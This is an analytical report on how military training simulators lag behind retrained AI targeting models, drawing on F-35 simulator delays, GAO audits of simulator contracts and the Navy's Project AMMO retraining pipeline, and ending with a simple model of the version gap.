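# Keeping training simulators current with frequently retrained targeting models

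## What has to be kept current: the model, the trainer and the scenarios

Military crews do much of their practice on simulators, which avoid the flying hours, crowded ranges and risk of being observed that come with live exercises. Some of the systems they train for now contain a targeting model, a machine-learned classifier or detector that finds and labels possible targets in sensor data. A developer can retrain such a model in days, but the trainer (the simulator or other device on which operators practise) often runs older software, and its exercises may take months or years to catch up. Keeping a trainer current means updating it and its exercises to match the retrained model, or establishing that the mismatch does no harm for a particular kind of practice.

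Suppose a drone crew trains for several weeks with a targeting model that labels truck-mounted cranes as missile launchers, because a folded boom can look like a launch tube from above. The instructors have built an exercise around this mistake, and the crew learns to doubt the label "launcher" on anything that might be a crane truck and to trust it elsewhere. Shortly before the crew deploys, the developer retrains the model on new footage of crane trucks. The new version labels them correctly, but it also labels some fuel tankers as launchers, which the old version never did. The crew, still following what it learned in training, will hesitate over a real launcher that resembles a crane truck and accept the launcher label on a tanker.

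The case is invented, though its first half has a real counterpart. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and models to the U.S. military, describes a vessel detector whose first version labelled cars and trucks on a bridge as dredges because it lacked relevant training data. A second version, trained on 88,000 labels from footage of the site, no longer made this mistake. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the company reports gains on all the standard measures of accuracy. Those gains would not rule out a tanker problem, because a model's average accuracy can rise even as it starts to get wrong some cases it previously got right.

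### From sensor data to a decision

Many targeting models for imagery are neural-network object detectors. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested several for a European defence project, including the widely used YOLO series. In YOLO, a single network processes the whole image and predicts a set of boxes, with a probability for each class of object. For the crane truck, the old version might give "launcher" a probability of 0.74, "truck" 0.22 and all other classes the remaining 0.04. The most probable class becomes the label, and its probability, 0.74, is the confidence score.

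The model's confidence score is easy to misread. It comes from the same calculation as the label, and 74 of every 100 detections scored at 74 percent will be right only if engineers have calibrated the scores by checking them against known answers and correcting them.

The screen shows only detections that score at or above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but loses some real objects, a trade-off that *Intelligent ROI-Based Vehicle Counting Framework for Automated Traffic Monitoring* (2026) explains for traffic cameras. In military use the operator may set the threshold. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) quotes Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, deputy chief of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by applying machine learning to drone video, describing a "slide rule" of confidence. He said some operators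 might want only detections at 80 percent or higher, while others might go down to 20 percent to catch things a human would not normally see. The crane truck appears as a launcher with the slider at 20 but not at 80, so two crews who practise on the same version of the model at different settings can come away with different ideas of what it gets wrong.

A threshold that suits one setting may not suit the next. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of road scenes in which researchers tuned thresholds once, on images like those in the training set, and then ran the detectors on different kinds of images. In one study, the detector erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. Neither method guarantees a particular rate of misses once conditions change. The studies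 concern cars rather than weapons, but the thresholds work in the same way, so a crew that has come to prefer the 80 percent setting in a trainer has no assurance about what that setting will hide in the field.

In Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, a possible target appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts review and validate the label. A user can then select the target, compare the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every minute and a half. That figure covers a whole force and doesn't show how long each label was reviewed,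 but it suggests that much may depend on how quickly operators can recognize which labels need a second look.

### Why developers retrain, and what else changes when they do

Retraining adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, using a new or enlarged set of labelled examples. Developers do it when the scenes in front of the sensor no longer resemble the original examples, for instance because the terrain is different. Floyd said that a model trained on data from one region might make a few silly mistakes in another, such as labelling a palm tree as a person. His team's remedy was a "train AI" button. When an analyst pressed it, the software captured the video frames on either side of the mistake, people relabelled them, and the developer retrained the model and sent it back to the field, sometimes in less than a day. He also expected each region to have its own model, with operators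 choosing among them. A trainer may then have to match several current versions at once.

New enemy equipment requires new classes, or new examples of existing ones. So do decoys, because a model trained only on real launchers has had no examples from which to learn how inflatable ones differ. A new camera, or the same camera at a different height, changes how every object in view looks.

Liezenga and colleagues measured something close to that last case. They took detectors that other developers had trained largely on everyday photographs, trained them further on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs, and tested both versions on military images. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is out of 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and draws fewer false boxes. For the strongest detector, the extra training raised the score on aerial images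 from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered the score on ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9. The other detectors also improved on aerial images and got worse on ground-level ones.

When the model trained on additional footage from one viewpoint, its performance on the other fell. However, all the aerial images came from a site in France and all the ground images from Norway, so nobody can separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of place. The test also had only two classes, person and vehicle. A developer who mixed the old examples in with the new would probably lose less performance.

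This happens because a network uses the same weights to classify many different images, and training shifts those weights in whatever direction reduces the average error over the examples. A shift that stops the network from labelling crane trucks as launchers also affects how it classifies whatever resembles them, and a fuel tanker that was near the border between two classes may end up on the wrong side. Engineers call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) trace the principle to Sculley and colleagues, who drew it from their experience at Google. Their example is a smaller change than retraining, in which switching the default value of one input from 0 to -1 can drastically change the behaviour of the entire system. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) states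 that developers have trouble localising a change when they retrain, because altering a small part and training again changes the whole model.

Conventional software is easier to keep up with because programmers divide it into modules with clear boundaries. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) warns that complex learned models can erode those boundaries. When a programmer changes how a cockpit display shows fuel, the release notes can list that function, and an instructor can decide what to teach. A fault in one module can still affect another, but testers know where to look first. A release note for the retrained targeting model might list "improved performance on crane trucks". The note could be accurate, but an instructor who relied on it would not think to cover tankers, even if retraining had also changed how the model handles them.

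The tanker is an example of a new error, also called a negative flip, which is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Negative flips are most likely when the number of classes grows, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), and new enemy equipment often adds classes. In extreme cases they affect high-confidence images as well as doubtful ones near the border between classes, so a crew cannot rely on a high confidence threshold to keep them off the screen.

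### Three things that go out of date separately

The most obvious thing to keep current is the copy of the targeting model inside the trainer. If it is the old version, every hour of practice reinforces the crew's rule about crane trucks.

Installing a new model does not update the scenario library, which holds the trainer's exercises with their targets, decoys, terrain and teaching points. Suppose the technicians load the new version and leave the library alone. The crane-truck exercise still runs, but it no longer serves its purpose because the model now identifies the truck correctly. No exercise contains a fuel tanker, because nobody had a reason to write one, so the crew could finish a full course on the correct version without seeing its characteristic mistake.

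The operator's mental model, meaning the operator's belief about when the targeting model is right and when it is wrong, can lag behind both. The crew's rule about the word "launcher" is a simple example. A software update cannot change this belief. Crews who trained last year keep last year's rule until practice, instruction or a bad surprise replaces it, even if the trainer has since been updated.

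Air Force procedure already checks a trainer's software separately from the threats it depicts. Under the U.S. Air Force's standing instruction, *Management of Air Force Operational Training and Undergraduate Aircrew Training Systems* (2023), simulator certification checks a device's hardware and software baselines. In simulator validation, staff compare the device with current intelligence about the threat and how it interacts with the real system. The instruction requires each at least once every 48 months, an interval that dates from when software changed more slowly. A 2019 U.S. Air Force briefing likewise listed lack of concurrence with the weapon system and delay in simulating adversary systems as separate problems. In *Hyper-Concurrency* (2023), Fields, Mobeck and colleagues, who work for the avionics and simulator maker Collins Aerospace, add that simulated threat environments need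 frequent updates of their own to keep up with national intelligence. None of this covers the crews' mental model, so a trainer could pass both checks while every crew that used it still believed something false about the fielded version.

It is hard to say how much harm that false belief does in practice, because there is little published evidence on weapon crews working with retrained models. Armed forces may have run trials that they haven't published. The closest evidence comes from laboratory studies of people who take advice from AI systems, and from experience with civil aviation and ordinary aircraft software, so any conclusions about weapon crews are inferences. The crane-truck case describes a plausible mechanism, but not how often it affects crews.

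### How current is current enough

Concurrency is the military term for the match between a trainer and the system it represents. The U.S. Air Force defines it as a training system's configuration and operation matching the fielded system's configuration and functionality "to the extent necessary to provide required training". For a training device, the match covers the operational flight program (the mission software that runs on an aircraft's own computers), other mission software, weapons, hardware and third-party systems. The definition does not mention targeting models, but they would presumably count as mission software or third-party systems.

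The limiting words at the end of the definition matter most. The same phrase appears in a 2017 Air Force plan quoted by Fields and colleagues, but senior officers sometimes omit it. AFLCMC's *PEO Training* (2025), a slide deck from the Air Force organisation that buys simulators, quotes Lt. Gen. Scott Pleus, then acting vice chief of staff, as saying without any such limit that simulators "must be concurrent" with their weapon systems, weapons and stores. Taken literally, that would require updating a trainer after every retraining of the model, even when the change affects nothing a crew practises.

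Under the actual definition, whether a simulator needs the latest targeting model depends on the training task. A crew can rehearse radio procedure or shift handovers with last year's model, but a crew learning when to believe the label "launcher" needs the current one, because it is learning the model's pattern of right and wrong answers, which retraining changes. Similarly, under the Air Force's planning guidance, planners are to identify the critical training tasks that concurrency affects and, where new training capability arrives in stages, to put safety tasks first, then warfighting tasks, then full mission rehearsal. Judging a target label seems to be a warfighting task, and arguably also a safety task when the labeled vehicle may be a civilian tanker.

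Because of the limiting words, someone must also find out which answers changed before anyone can decide how closely the trainer must match. For a conventional update, the list of altered functions is a reasonable starting point. For a retrained model, no such list exists until someone runs both versions on the same images and compares the results. One way to compare them is to compute a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right.

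## Why military simulators fall behind the weapons they represent

An instructor can learn what to teach by comparing two versions of a targeting model, but crews can't practise against the new version until someone has put it into the trainer. With ordinary aircraft software, this step has often taken years. Fields and colleagues blame the order in which engineers work, divided budgets, restricted technical data and security rules. They have a reason to dwell on the faults of the current way of building trainers, because they are arguing for a new one, but government auditors and testers have documented several of the same problems on particular aircraft.

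### The trainer comes last

Engineers usually update the aircraft first, then the systems that test it, and then the trainer. Each team needs the finished work of the team before it, so a month's delay on the aircraft tends to delay the trainer by a month too.

The trainer team may also have more to build than the aircraft team did. Fields and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that receives a new targeting datalink, a radio link for sharing data about targets. The aircraft needs the radio and new mission software. The trainer needs the same software, a simulated radio, and models of how the radio's signals travel and how the datalink behaves. An older trainer may have none of these. A retrained targeting model could create similar work. If the new version mislabels fuel tankers, crews will see the mistake in the trainer only if the simulated tankers look enough like real ones to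 trigger it.

To avoid the wait, the Pentagon has sometimes bought the aircraft and the trainer under a single contract, so that companies develop both at once. The trainer team then has to build to a design that keeps changing. Engineers have also installed real aircraft computers in trainers, which keeps the trainer closely matched to the aircraft but takes parts that the production line needs. Rehosting (running the aircraft's own software on the trainer's computers) leaves those parts for production, but the trainer team still has to wait for the manufacturer to supply the software in a usable form.

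### Data, designs and approvals

A trainer team depends on the aircraft's manufacturer for technical data. When the manufacturer is short of engineers, it assigns them to the aircraft first, which delays the trainer team's requests. If the manufacturer also owns the rights to the data, the government may have to negotiate and pay for it before the work can start.

Many simulators also have proprietary designs that make it expensive to replace an obsolete computer or operating system, which a team may have to do before it can load anything new. Carberry (2022), in *Air Force Aims for Common Virtual Training Environment*, counts about 2,400 virtual training devices in use by the U.S. Air Force and its foreign partners, from desktop trainers to full-motion simulators inside 360-degree domes. With so many kinds of device, engineers may have to adapt one aircraft update several times. Common simulator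 standards are meant to reduce this work.

Security rules limit who can do the work and where. A model of a classified sensor can run only on computers cleared for it, and Fields and colleagues report that systems at different classification levels are hard to connect. Before a simulator can support weapons testing, engineers must also verify that they built the model as specified and validate that it behaves like the real aircraft. Officials then accredit it, formally deciding that it is good enough for a stated use. For the F-35's latest simulator model, planners allowed at least a year or so between a first working version and accreditation.

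Each of these steps can take as long for a small change as for a large one. A retrained targeting model may differ from the old one only in its weights, but if the vendor owns the weights and the simulator is in a classified facility, the simulator team still needs a licence, a cleared installation and some form of approval.

### Money and contracts

Different programme offices often fund the aircraft and its trainer, so one office can approve an aircraft upgrade without paying for the matching change to the trainer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Maj. Gen. Marke Gibson of the Air Staff told a House panel that simulators need sustained investment to keep pace with aircraft upgrades, and warned of "negative training" when the two diverge.

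GAO's *Contract Management* (2006), a review by the U.S. Congress's audit agency, gives the fullest account of how simulators fall behind. In 1997 the Air Force classed its simulators for the F-15C, F-15E, F-16 and AWACS radar aircraft as "obsolete or grossly non-concurrent". Air Force instructions called for funding simulator changes at the same time as aircraft changes, and for giving training systems the same priority as the aircraft they supported, but simulators kept losing the competition for procurement funds.

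The Air Force responded by buying training by the hour instead of buying simulators. Contractors would own and run the simulators and keep them matched to the aircraft, and the Air Force would pay from its operating budget, where it expected less competition for money. But it still budgeted too little, setting aside $266 million for fiscal years 2002 to 2007 when planners estimated that the programme needed $790 million. In 2004 the Pentagon ordered the Air Force to link the F/A-22 fighter into the simulator network sooner, and the $57 million for this came from the simulator budget instead of the F/A-22's.

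The F-16 simulator contract went worst. The contractor, a Lockheed Martin company, had bid about $70 million below the government's estimate. It did so by spreading its development costs over all the simulator sites the Air Force hoped to open, although the contract guaranteed fewer. When sites opened late or not at all, the company could not recover those costs. In April 2003 it stopped work on updating the simulators to match the aircraft, saying the contract did not cover it.

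The Air Force's scoring system barely reflected the change. The Air Force awarded extra contract years for good performance, and half of each contractor's score came from pilot and crew satisfaction. Concurrency was not a separate item on any of the Air Force score sheets that GAO examined, though the Army gave it 20 percent of the score in its helicopter contract. Air Force officials told GAO that pilots had a reason to give high marks, because a low mark might suggest that their training had been inadequate and needed repeating. The F-16 contractor was rated "very good" for the period in which it stopped the concurrency work and "satisfactory" from July 2003 to January 2005, and it earned a one-year extension.

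Congress then restricted this kind of contract in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2007. The Air Force told GAO that it would go back to buying simulators and stop offering extra contract years as a reward, and that it had set aside the full funding. The Army kept that incentive. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, but its summary of the Air Force's response includes no new measure of concurrency. Buying simulators also returned them to the procurement budget, where they had lost the competition for funds before.

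Later GAO reviews suggest that the problem of priorities persisted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported GAO's finding that the Air Force's major commands were setting their own investment plans and standards for virtual training because nobody had overall responsibility. In a further review, GAO recommended a risk-based investment strategy for virtual training, and the Pentagon agreed.

An Air Force that bought targeting-model trainers today could easily repeat the scoring mistake. Crews can say whether a simulator session felt realistic, but they cannot report that the trainer's model is two versions out of date unless someone has told them which version they will encounter in the field.

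### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The best-documented recent case is the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated F-35s against simulated enemy aircraft and air defences. The Pentagon originally wanted it for testing because open-air ranges cannot reproduce modern threats in realistic types and densities, as its operational test office, DOT&E, explained in its 2020 report. A joint Air Force and Navy organisation now manages the environment and the threat models. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the aircraft programme for all the services, manages the simulated aircraft, known as "F-35-in-a-box".

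Integrating that simulated aircraft into the environment took years, partly because of a dispute over who owned the software. In November 2019 Lt. Gen. Eric Fick, who led the F-35 programme, said that a disagreement with Lockheed Martin over nine algorithms had delayed the initial integration, according to Host (2019), writing for Jane's. Aviation Week's *Lockheed And Pentagon Joust Over Lucrative F-35 Data Rights* attributes a delay of two and a half years to the dispute. A Pentagon audit agency ruled in 2019 that Lockheed did not hold the rights to the algorithms because it had not developed them solely with its own money, and Lockheed appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Pentagon told Defense Daily that development of the simulator did not depend on the nine algorithms. That is hard to reconcile with Fick's account, unless engineers had found a way around them in the meantime.

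The F-35 simulator had problems besides ownership. In August 2020 the programme office concluded that it did not fully represent the aircraft and that testers could not use it until engineers had fixed it, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. Sixty-four test missions were still outstanding that September. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) again named the simulator as the main reason for delays in operational testing. Pilots flew the missions in September 2023, and DOT&E reports that the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when they began.

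By then a similar dispute threatened the next update. In July 2023 Lt. Col. James Petersen, whose squadron was setting up a second simulator site at Edwards Air Force Base in California, said that the programme office and Lockheed had not agreed terms for the data needed to simulate Block 4, the F-35's current package of upgrades. The Air Force had already bought the hardware. Defense One's *Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator*, which quotes Petersen, reports that Lockheed owned the technical data rights, so the Pentagon had to pay the company to install new software in simulators as well as in jets.

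The two sides settled in April 2024. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced an agreement that lets users begin putting current F-35 software into the Joint Simulation Environment and lets government programmers help maintain the software on the aircraft. The announcement leaves out the price and who now owns what. Integration of the next aircraft model began four months later.

### How long one update takes

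That next model is called 30S08. The letter in each F-35 software label shows what the version is for. 30R08 is the version in development and flight testing, 30P08 is the production version for the fleet, and 30S08 is the equivalent for the simulator. All three are for F-35s with the older onboard computers, known as TR-2.

Engineers began integrating 30S08 at the Navy's simulator site in Patuxent River, Maryland, in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the test office's report for fiscal year 2024, gave late fiscal 2025 (which ended on 30 September 2025) as the goal for a version usable for training. Accreditation for testing was to follow in fiscal 2026. A year later both dates had slipped. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the report for fiscal 2025, put the first working version in the last three months of 2025. One passage gives early fiscal 2027 (late 2026) for accreditation,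 while another gives July to September 2027 for both the Maryland and Nevada sites. The earlier date may apply to Maryland alone, but DOT&E does not explain the difference.

Going by the later date, the update will have taken about three years. However, crews don't need to wait for accreditation, because it concerns the simulator's use in operational tests. For training, the relevant delay is the time to a first working version, about 14 to 16 months under the 2025 plan. Pilots who trained on that version would be using a model that had passed only limited checks.

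The Nevada site, at Nellis Air Force Base, was further behind. The Air Force planned to open it by the end of 2025 with up to 12 F-35 cockpits running 30S02, the configuration pilots used for the 2023 tests. If the numbering works as it does for 30S08, 30S02 corresponds to the aircraft's 30R02 software. The fleet had received 30R07 in May 2022, so the site would have opened five releases behind the aircraft. The Air Force intended to add 30S08 during fiscal 2026.

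Pilots might have noticed little difference between the simulator and the jet despite the gap of five releases, because DOT&E found no significant improvement in capability through the latest releases for these aircraft. Concurrency, as the Air Force defines it, depends on how much of what a crew practises has changed, which the number of releases does not measure.

Future updates may take longer, because the programme has not paid for most of them. It plans to deliver another aircraft model, 40S03, for jets with newer computers, and has only one more under contract after that. DOT&E called this unacceptable and recommended funding a model for every release in the Block 4 programme. The programme office intends to order more once it has a firmer plan for the upgrades.

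### The aircraft software was late too

The aircraft software was itself far behind schedule, so the simulator's delays cannot be blamed entirely on the people who build and pay for simulators. The programme had planned to release 30R08 to the fleet in March 2023, after three rounds of development. By the end of September 2025, the software had gone through at least 13 rounds and still had not reached the fleet.

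In February 2024 the F-35 operational test team stopped testing 30R08 because of critical deficiencies and poor stability. It allowed limited testing to resume that October. During fiscal 2025 the team wrote 17 deficiency reports on the software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. (Ordinary software can therefore produce something like a targeting model's new errors.)

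Engineers began integrating 30S08 in August 2024, while the test team's stop order on the matching aircraft software was still in force. They could hardly finish an accurate copy while developers were still repairing the original. DOT&E does not break down the delay by cause, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much the data-rights dispute, funding and the wait for stable software each contributed.

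The jet software that the trainer had to match was also changing slowly. The programme originally planned to deliver new capabilities every six months, but in October 2021 it lengthened the interval to 12. After 30R07 reached the fleet in May 2022, these jets received no new release for at least 40 months. Despite that gap, the Nevada site was due to open with the configuration from the 2023 tests.

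This evidence shows that a trainer can fall years behind a weapon that hardly changes, so slowing the weapon's updates will not by itself keep a trainer current. It cannot show what would happen with a targeting model that developers retrain every few weeks. Some of the F-35's obstacles would arise only once. A settlement over data rights, for example, could cover every later version if the parties wrote it that way. Other obstacles return with each release, and these would be a bigger problem for a frequently retrained model. A programme that must fund, order and validate each simulator model separately can just about manage one a year, but could not manage one a month.

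### The everyday F-35 trainers

Most routine F-35 simulator training takes place in devices other than the Joint Simulation Environment. The main one is the Full Mission Simulator, in which pilots fly roughly half of their initial qualifying flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Lightning II Training*. *F-35 Program Office Fielding New Simulators for Mission Training* (Luckenbaugh, 2025) groups the Joint Simulation Environment with "full mission simulators", but Lockheed uses the term for its own separate training devices. Delays to the Joint Simulation Environment therefore do not prove that the Full Mission Simulator was also delayed, especially since a simulator for routine training does not need accreditation for operational tests.

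In *Ready for Any Mission* (February 2025), Lockheed Martin said it would put the 30P08 software into the everyday training devices during 2025, and that this "keeps the training devices concurrent" with what pilots experience in their aircraft.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the test office's dates. 30P08 is the production version of 30R08, which had not reached the fleet by the end of September 2025. If the trainers received it on Lockheed's schedule, they had it before the jets did, and pilots may have practised with functions that their aircraft did not yet have. That is also a concurrency failure, but a less familiar kind. Alternatively, Lockheed may have timed the trainer update to match the aircraft release and delayed both. The company does not give a date for each device.

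Trainers running 30P08 could not match every F-35 either. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 jets with the newer TR-3 computers, which run a different series of software. To get these aircraft working, the programme switched off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The newer jets still cannot fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. A pilot who moves from a 30P08 trainer to one of these jets will find fewer functions in the aircraft.

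There is little independent evidence to test Lockheed's assurance. DOT&E's 2025 report does not assess whether the Full Mission Simulators match the aircraft, and the GAO reports that describe problems with an F-35 simulator concern the one for operational testing. The most direct independent findings on everyday trainers are still those GAO published in 2006, which concern trainers for other aircraft, provided under a type of contract that Congress has since restricted. Those findings are a reason to check Lockheed's assurance, but they are not evidence that it is false.

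The number of training devices to keep current is also growing. Luckenbaugh reported that Navy Capt. James Rorer, who directs F-35 training systems, told a training and simulation conference in December 2025 that some partner countries will only ever own 20 or 40 of the jets and can get relevant mission practice only through simulation. Lockheed is beginning to field a smaller, cheaper trainer for this practice, and the Navy is developing another, called FENIX. As its full name indicates, FENIX emulates the aircraft without running its operational flight program, so its developers will presumably have to reproduce each relevant software change themselves.

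## How fast targeting models are retrained and how far behind a trainer falls

The F-35's simulator fell years behind the jet even though the jet's software was barely changing. Targeting models can change much faster. The best-documented American case is Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), in which the U.S. Navy retrains the target-recognition models on underwater mine-hunting drones. The Navy ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. DIU says an update that once took six months now takes a few days.

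That figure measures how long one update takes. How far a trainer falls behind depends on how often crews receive new model versions and how often someone updates the trainer, and there is much less public evidence on either.

### What Project AMMO does

AMMO's drones search the seabed with sonar and cameras, and an onboard model picks out possible mines. Sailors used to go through the footage themselves to tell explosives from fish traps. They still review images before clearing a shipping zone, Bloomberg reported in 2024.

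The model needs retraining because seabeds differ and opponents change their mines and tactics. Maj. Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that identifying objects on sand is different from identifying them on rock or among debris. Before AMMO, the Navy had to take a drone out of the ocean to install a new model. Now it can send the model remotely when the drone surfaces.

In *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, Edwards identifies Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as developers of the recognition models. Five software companies supply the tools around those models. In a Navy briefing, Chen (2025), a captain in the service's expeditionary warfare division, outlines how the tools work together. When a drone meets an unfamiliar object, developers retrain the model with the new data and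 track each training experiment. They then check the new model's performance, record which data and earlier versions it came from, and shrink it to fit the drone's limited storage. Once the model is in use, another tool monitors it for problems.

The team that runs a training simulator would want much of the same material. If the pipeline already stores each version with its test results, sending that team a copy should take little extra work. However, the published accounts of AMMO concentrate on getting models to the drones, and it is unclear whether anyone sends copies to simulator teams.

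### The 2023 exercise

DIU advertised for tools in May 2022 and chose the five companies that autumn. In autumn 2023 the Navy tried the pipeline in an exercise, an Integrated Battle Problem. Cmdr. Eli Ford, whose office manages underwater explosive ordnance disposal equipment, said that during the exercise the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and sent the models back to operators. Edwards reports DIU's finding that the pipeline cut update time by 97 percent. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives a fall from six months to a few days, which is consistent, since 3 percent of six months is five or six days.

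Domino Data Lab, whose platform connects the other tools, has published two different sets of figures. On 17 June 2024, the day DIU announced its result, Domino Data Lab (2024) said that deploying a model took two weeks instead of six months, and retraining one took two weeks instead of 12 months. Its later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives six days for each step. The pipeline may have improved in between, but Domino does not explain the change. It also does not say whether the two steps run one after the other, in which case a full update would take 12 days. The case study credits Ford with a remark that the earlier press release attributed, word for word, to DIU's director, Doug Beck.

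DIU's figure is the better one to use because it comes from the government side and concerns a particular exercise. It is also close to the estimate Ksiazek separately gave Bloomberg of less than a week to deploy a model. But DIU ran the project and had an interest in its success. A 97 percent cut in updating time also does not show whether the new models found more mines, or which objects they began to get wrong.

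The vendors finished deploying their parts of the fast-update pipeline in April 2024, according to Verdict (2024), almost two years after DIU's advertisement.

### The contract linked to the Strait of Hormuz

The Navy has kept paying for AMMO. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported a 2025 award that extended the work beyond mine-hunting. A larger contract followed in April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz during a tenuous ceasefire between the United States and Iran.

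Many later accounts of that contract rest on a Reuters report by Stone (2026), *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*. Stone quotes Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, on a hypothetical case in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic are sent to Hormuz. With Domino's software, he said, the Navy "could be ready in a week rather than a year". The Navy gave Reuters no comment, and Robinson's claim is not evidence that the Navy retrained any drone for Iranian mines in a week.

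The Department of War describes the purchase more broadly, as machine-learning software for systems throughout the department. According to its notice, the first year is worth $16.6 million, and the contract reaches its headline value of $99.7 million only if the Navy exercises all four yearly options.

### Other fast updates

Some companies claim to work faster still. Striveworks, a Texas software company, demonstrated its system to the Navy on several vessels at once and said it could deliver retrained models in hours. In *Striveworks Demonstrates Ability to Update AI Continuously at Sea*, its chief executive, Jim Rebesco, told Burgess that the company usually aims to have a new model trained, tested and validated within 24 hours, and mostly beats that. These are the company's own claims. Rebesco also said that by then "you know exactly what the performance is", but an instructor would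 still need to know which mistakes are new.

In October 2026, another company, Applied Intuition, announced a contract to put a perception system on five U.S. destroyers. The system combines camera and infrared images, labels nearby vessels for the bridge crew and sends selected clips ashore for retraining. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) argues that the Navy is really buying this retraining loop. The installation date isn't public, so the system has no record of updates to examine yet.

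Maven's deputy chief said in 2018 that retrained models sometimes returned to the field in less than a day. The 2026 explainer from CSIS gives no current retraining interval, and a single figure might mislead. According to the explainer, Maven Smart System can display detections from outside AI systems as well as from Maven's own models, so one operator may see labels from several models that different developers update on different dates. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and a claim by Palantir, the system's main contractor, that the number doubles every six months. A single update could therefore change what a very large number of people see.

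Officials often cite Ukraine as the reason to update technology quickly. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, his prepared remarks for a May 2025 congressional hearing (the cover says 2024), Beck pointed to how fast technology changes there and said the Pentagon must be able to update many of its own capabilities "within weeks or even days". He was speaking about military technology in general, so his remarks do not establish how often anyone retrains the targeting models on Ukrainian drones. Burgess reports that Striveworks' software has been used in the war but gives no update interval.

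Fast updating does not appear to have become routine. In September 2025, two years after the AMMO exercise, a military group working on unmanned systems asked companies for better computer vision at sea. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025) states that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" and lists sending models to vehicles over the air among the unsolved problems. AMMO had apparently solved that problem for one family of drones, but other programmes were still looking for a solution.

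### A fast update is not a frequent one

A team that can produce a model in six days could release one every six days, or twice a year when a new kind of mine turns up. Ford's account describes one round of collecting data, retraining and sending the model back. There does not seem to be a public log of the versions each AMMO crew has received since then, or one for Maven or Striveworks.

Crews may also receive a release at different times. A drone that gets its model when it surfaces can run the old version until its dive ends, while another drone in the same unit already has the new one. Commanders may hold back an update during an operation, or use it only where the seabed resembles the new training data.

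The Navy's incentives favour more frequent releases. Its July 2026 strategy for data and AI centres on a five-step cycle for turning raw information into battlefield results, according to the Naval Postgraduate School (2026). Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that the strategy measures progress by the average time from sensor data to operational effect. The Pentagon also has a 30-day target for new AI models. Holding a model back for a week so crews could practise with it would lengthen the Navy's average time, even if the crews then made fewer mistakes.

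### Working out the version gap

Without fielding records, people outside these programmes cannot calculate how far behind a real trainer is, but they can calculate how far behind one would be under different schedules. The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from AMMO or any other programme.

Suppose a developer releases a model every M days, and technicians refresh the trainer every S days. The copy they install is a snapshot of the newest version from L days earlier, because they need time to obtain it, adapt it and test it. The snapshot is L days old on the day of the refresh and L + S days old just before the next one, so its average age is L + S/2. Dividing by the time between releases gives the average version gap:

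(L + S/2) / M

Suppose the targeting model is retrained every 14 days (M), the simulator is refreshed every 180 days (S), and each snapshot of the model is 60 days old when it reaches the simulator (L). A value of 180 days for S is reasonable, since some simulation programmes issue new baselines every six months. The snapshot is then on average 60 + 90 = 150 days old, which puts the simulator about 150/14 ≈ 10.7 releases behind. The gap grows from about four releases just after a refresh to about 17 just before the next.

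If the trainer's schedule stays the same but the developer releases a model only every 180 days, roughly the pace before AMMO, the snapshot is still 150 days old on average but only about 0.8 of a release behind (150/180). A trainer team can therefore go from less than one release behind to more than ten solely because the developer starts releasing models more often.

Cutting the preparation time L from 60 days to three reduces the average gap only from 10.7 releases to 6.6. Most of the remaining gap comes from the six-month wait between refreshes.

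An average gap does not show how often a crew would find the newest version in the trainer. For that, assume that release dates fall at random relative to refreshes, and keep M at 14 and L at three. When the technicians take their snapshot, the next release is somewhere between zero and 14 days away. There is a 3 in 14 chance that it comes out before they have installed the copy, in which case the trainer is never current during that six-month period. Otherwise the trainer is current for somewhere between zero and 11 days, or 5.5 on average. Multiplying 11/14 by 5.5 gives about 4.3 current days in every 180, or 2.4 percent of the time. The general formula is:

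(M − L)² / (2MS)

It applies when L is shorter than M and the trainer's refreshes are at least M − L days apart.

If the technicians instead start work after every release, the trainer is out of date only for the three days they need. It is current for the other 11 days of each 14-day cycle, or about 79 percent of the time (1 − L/M).

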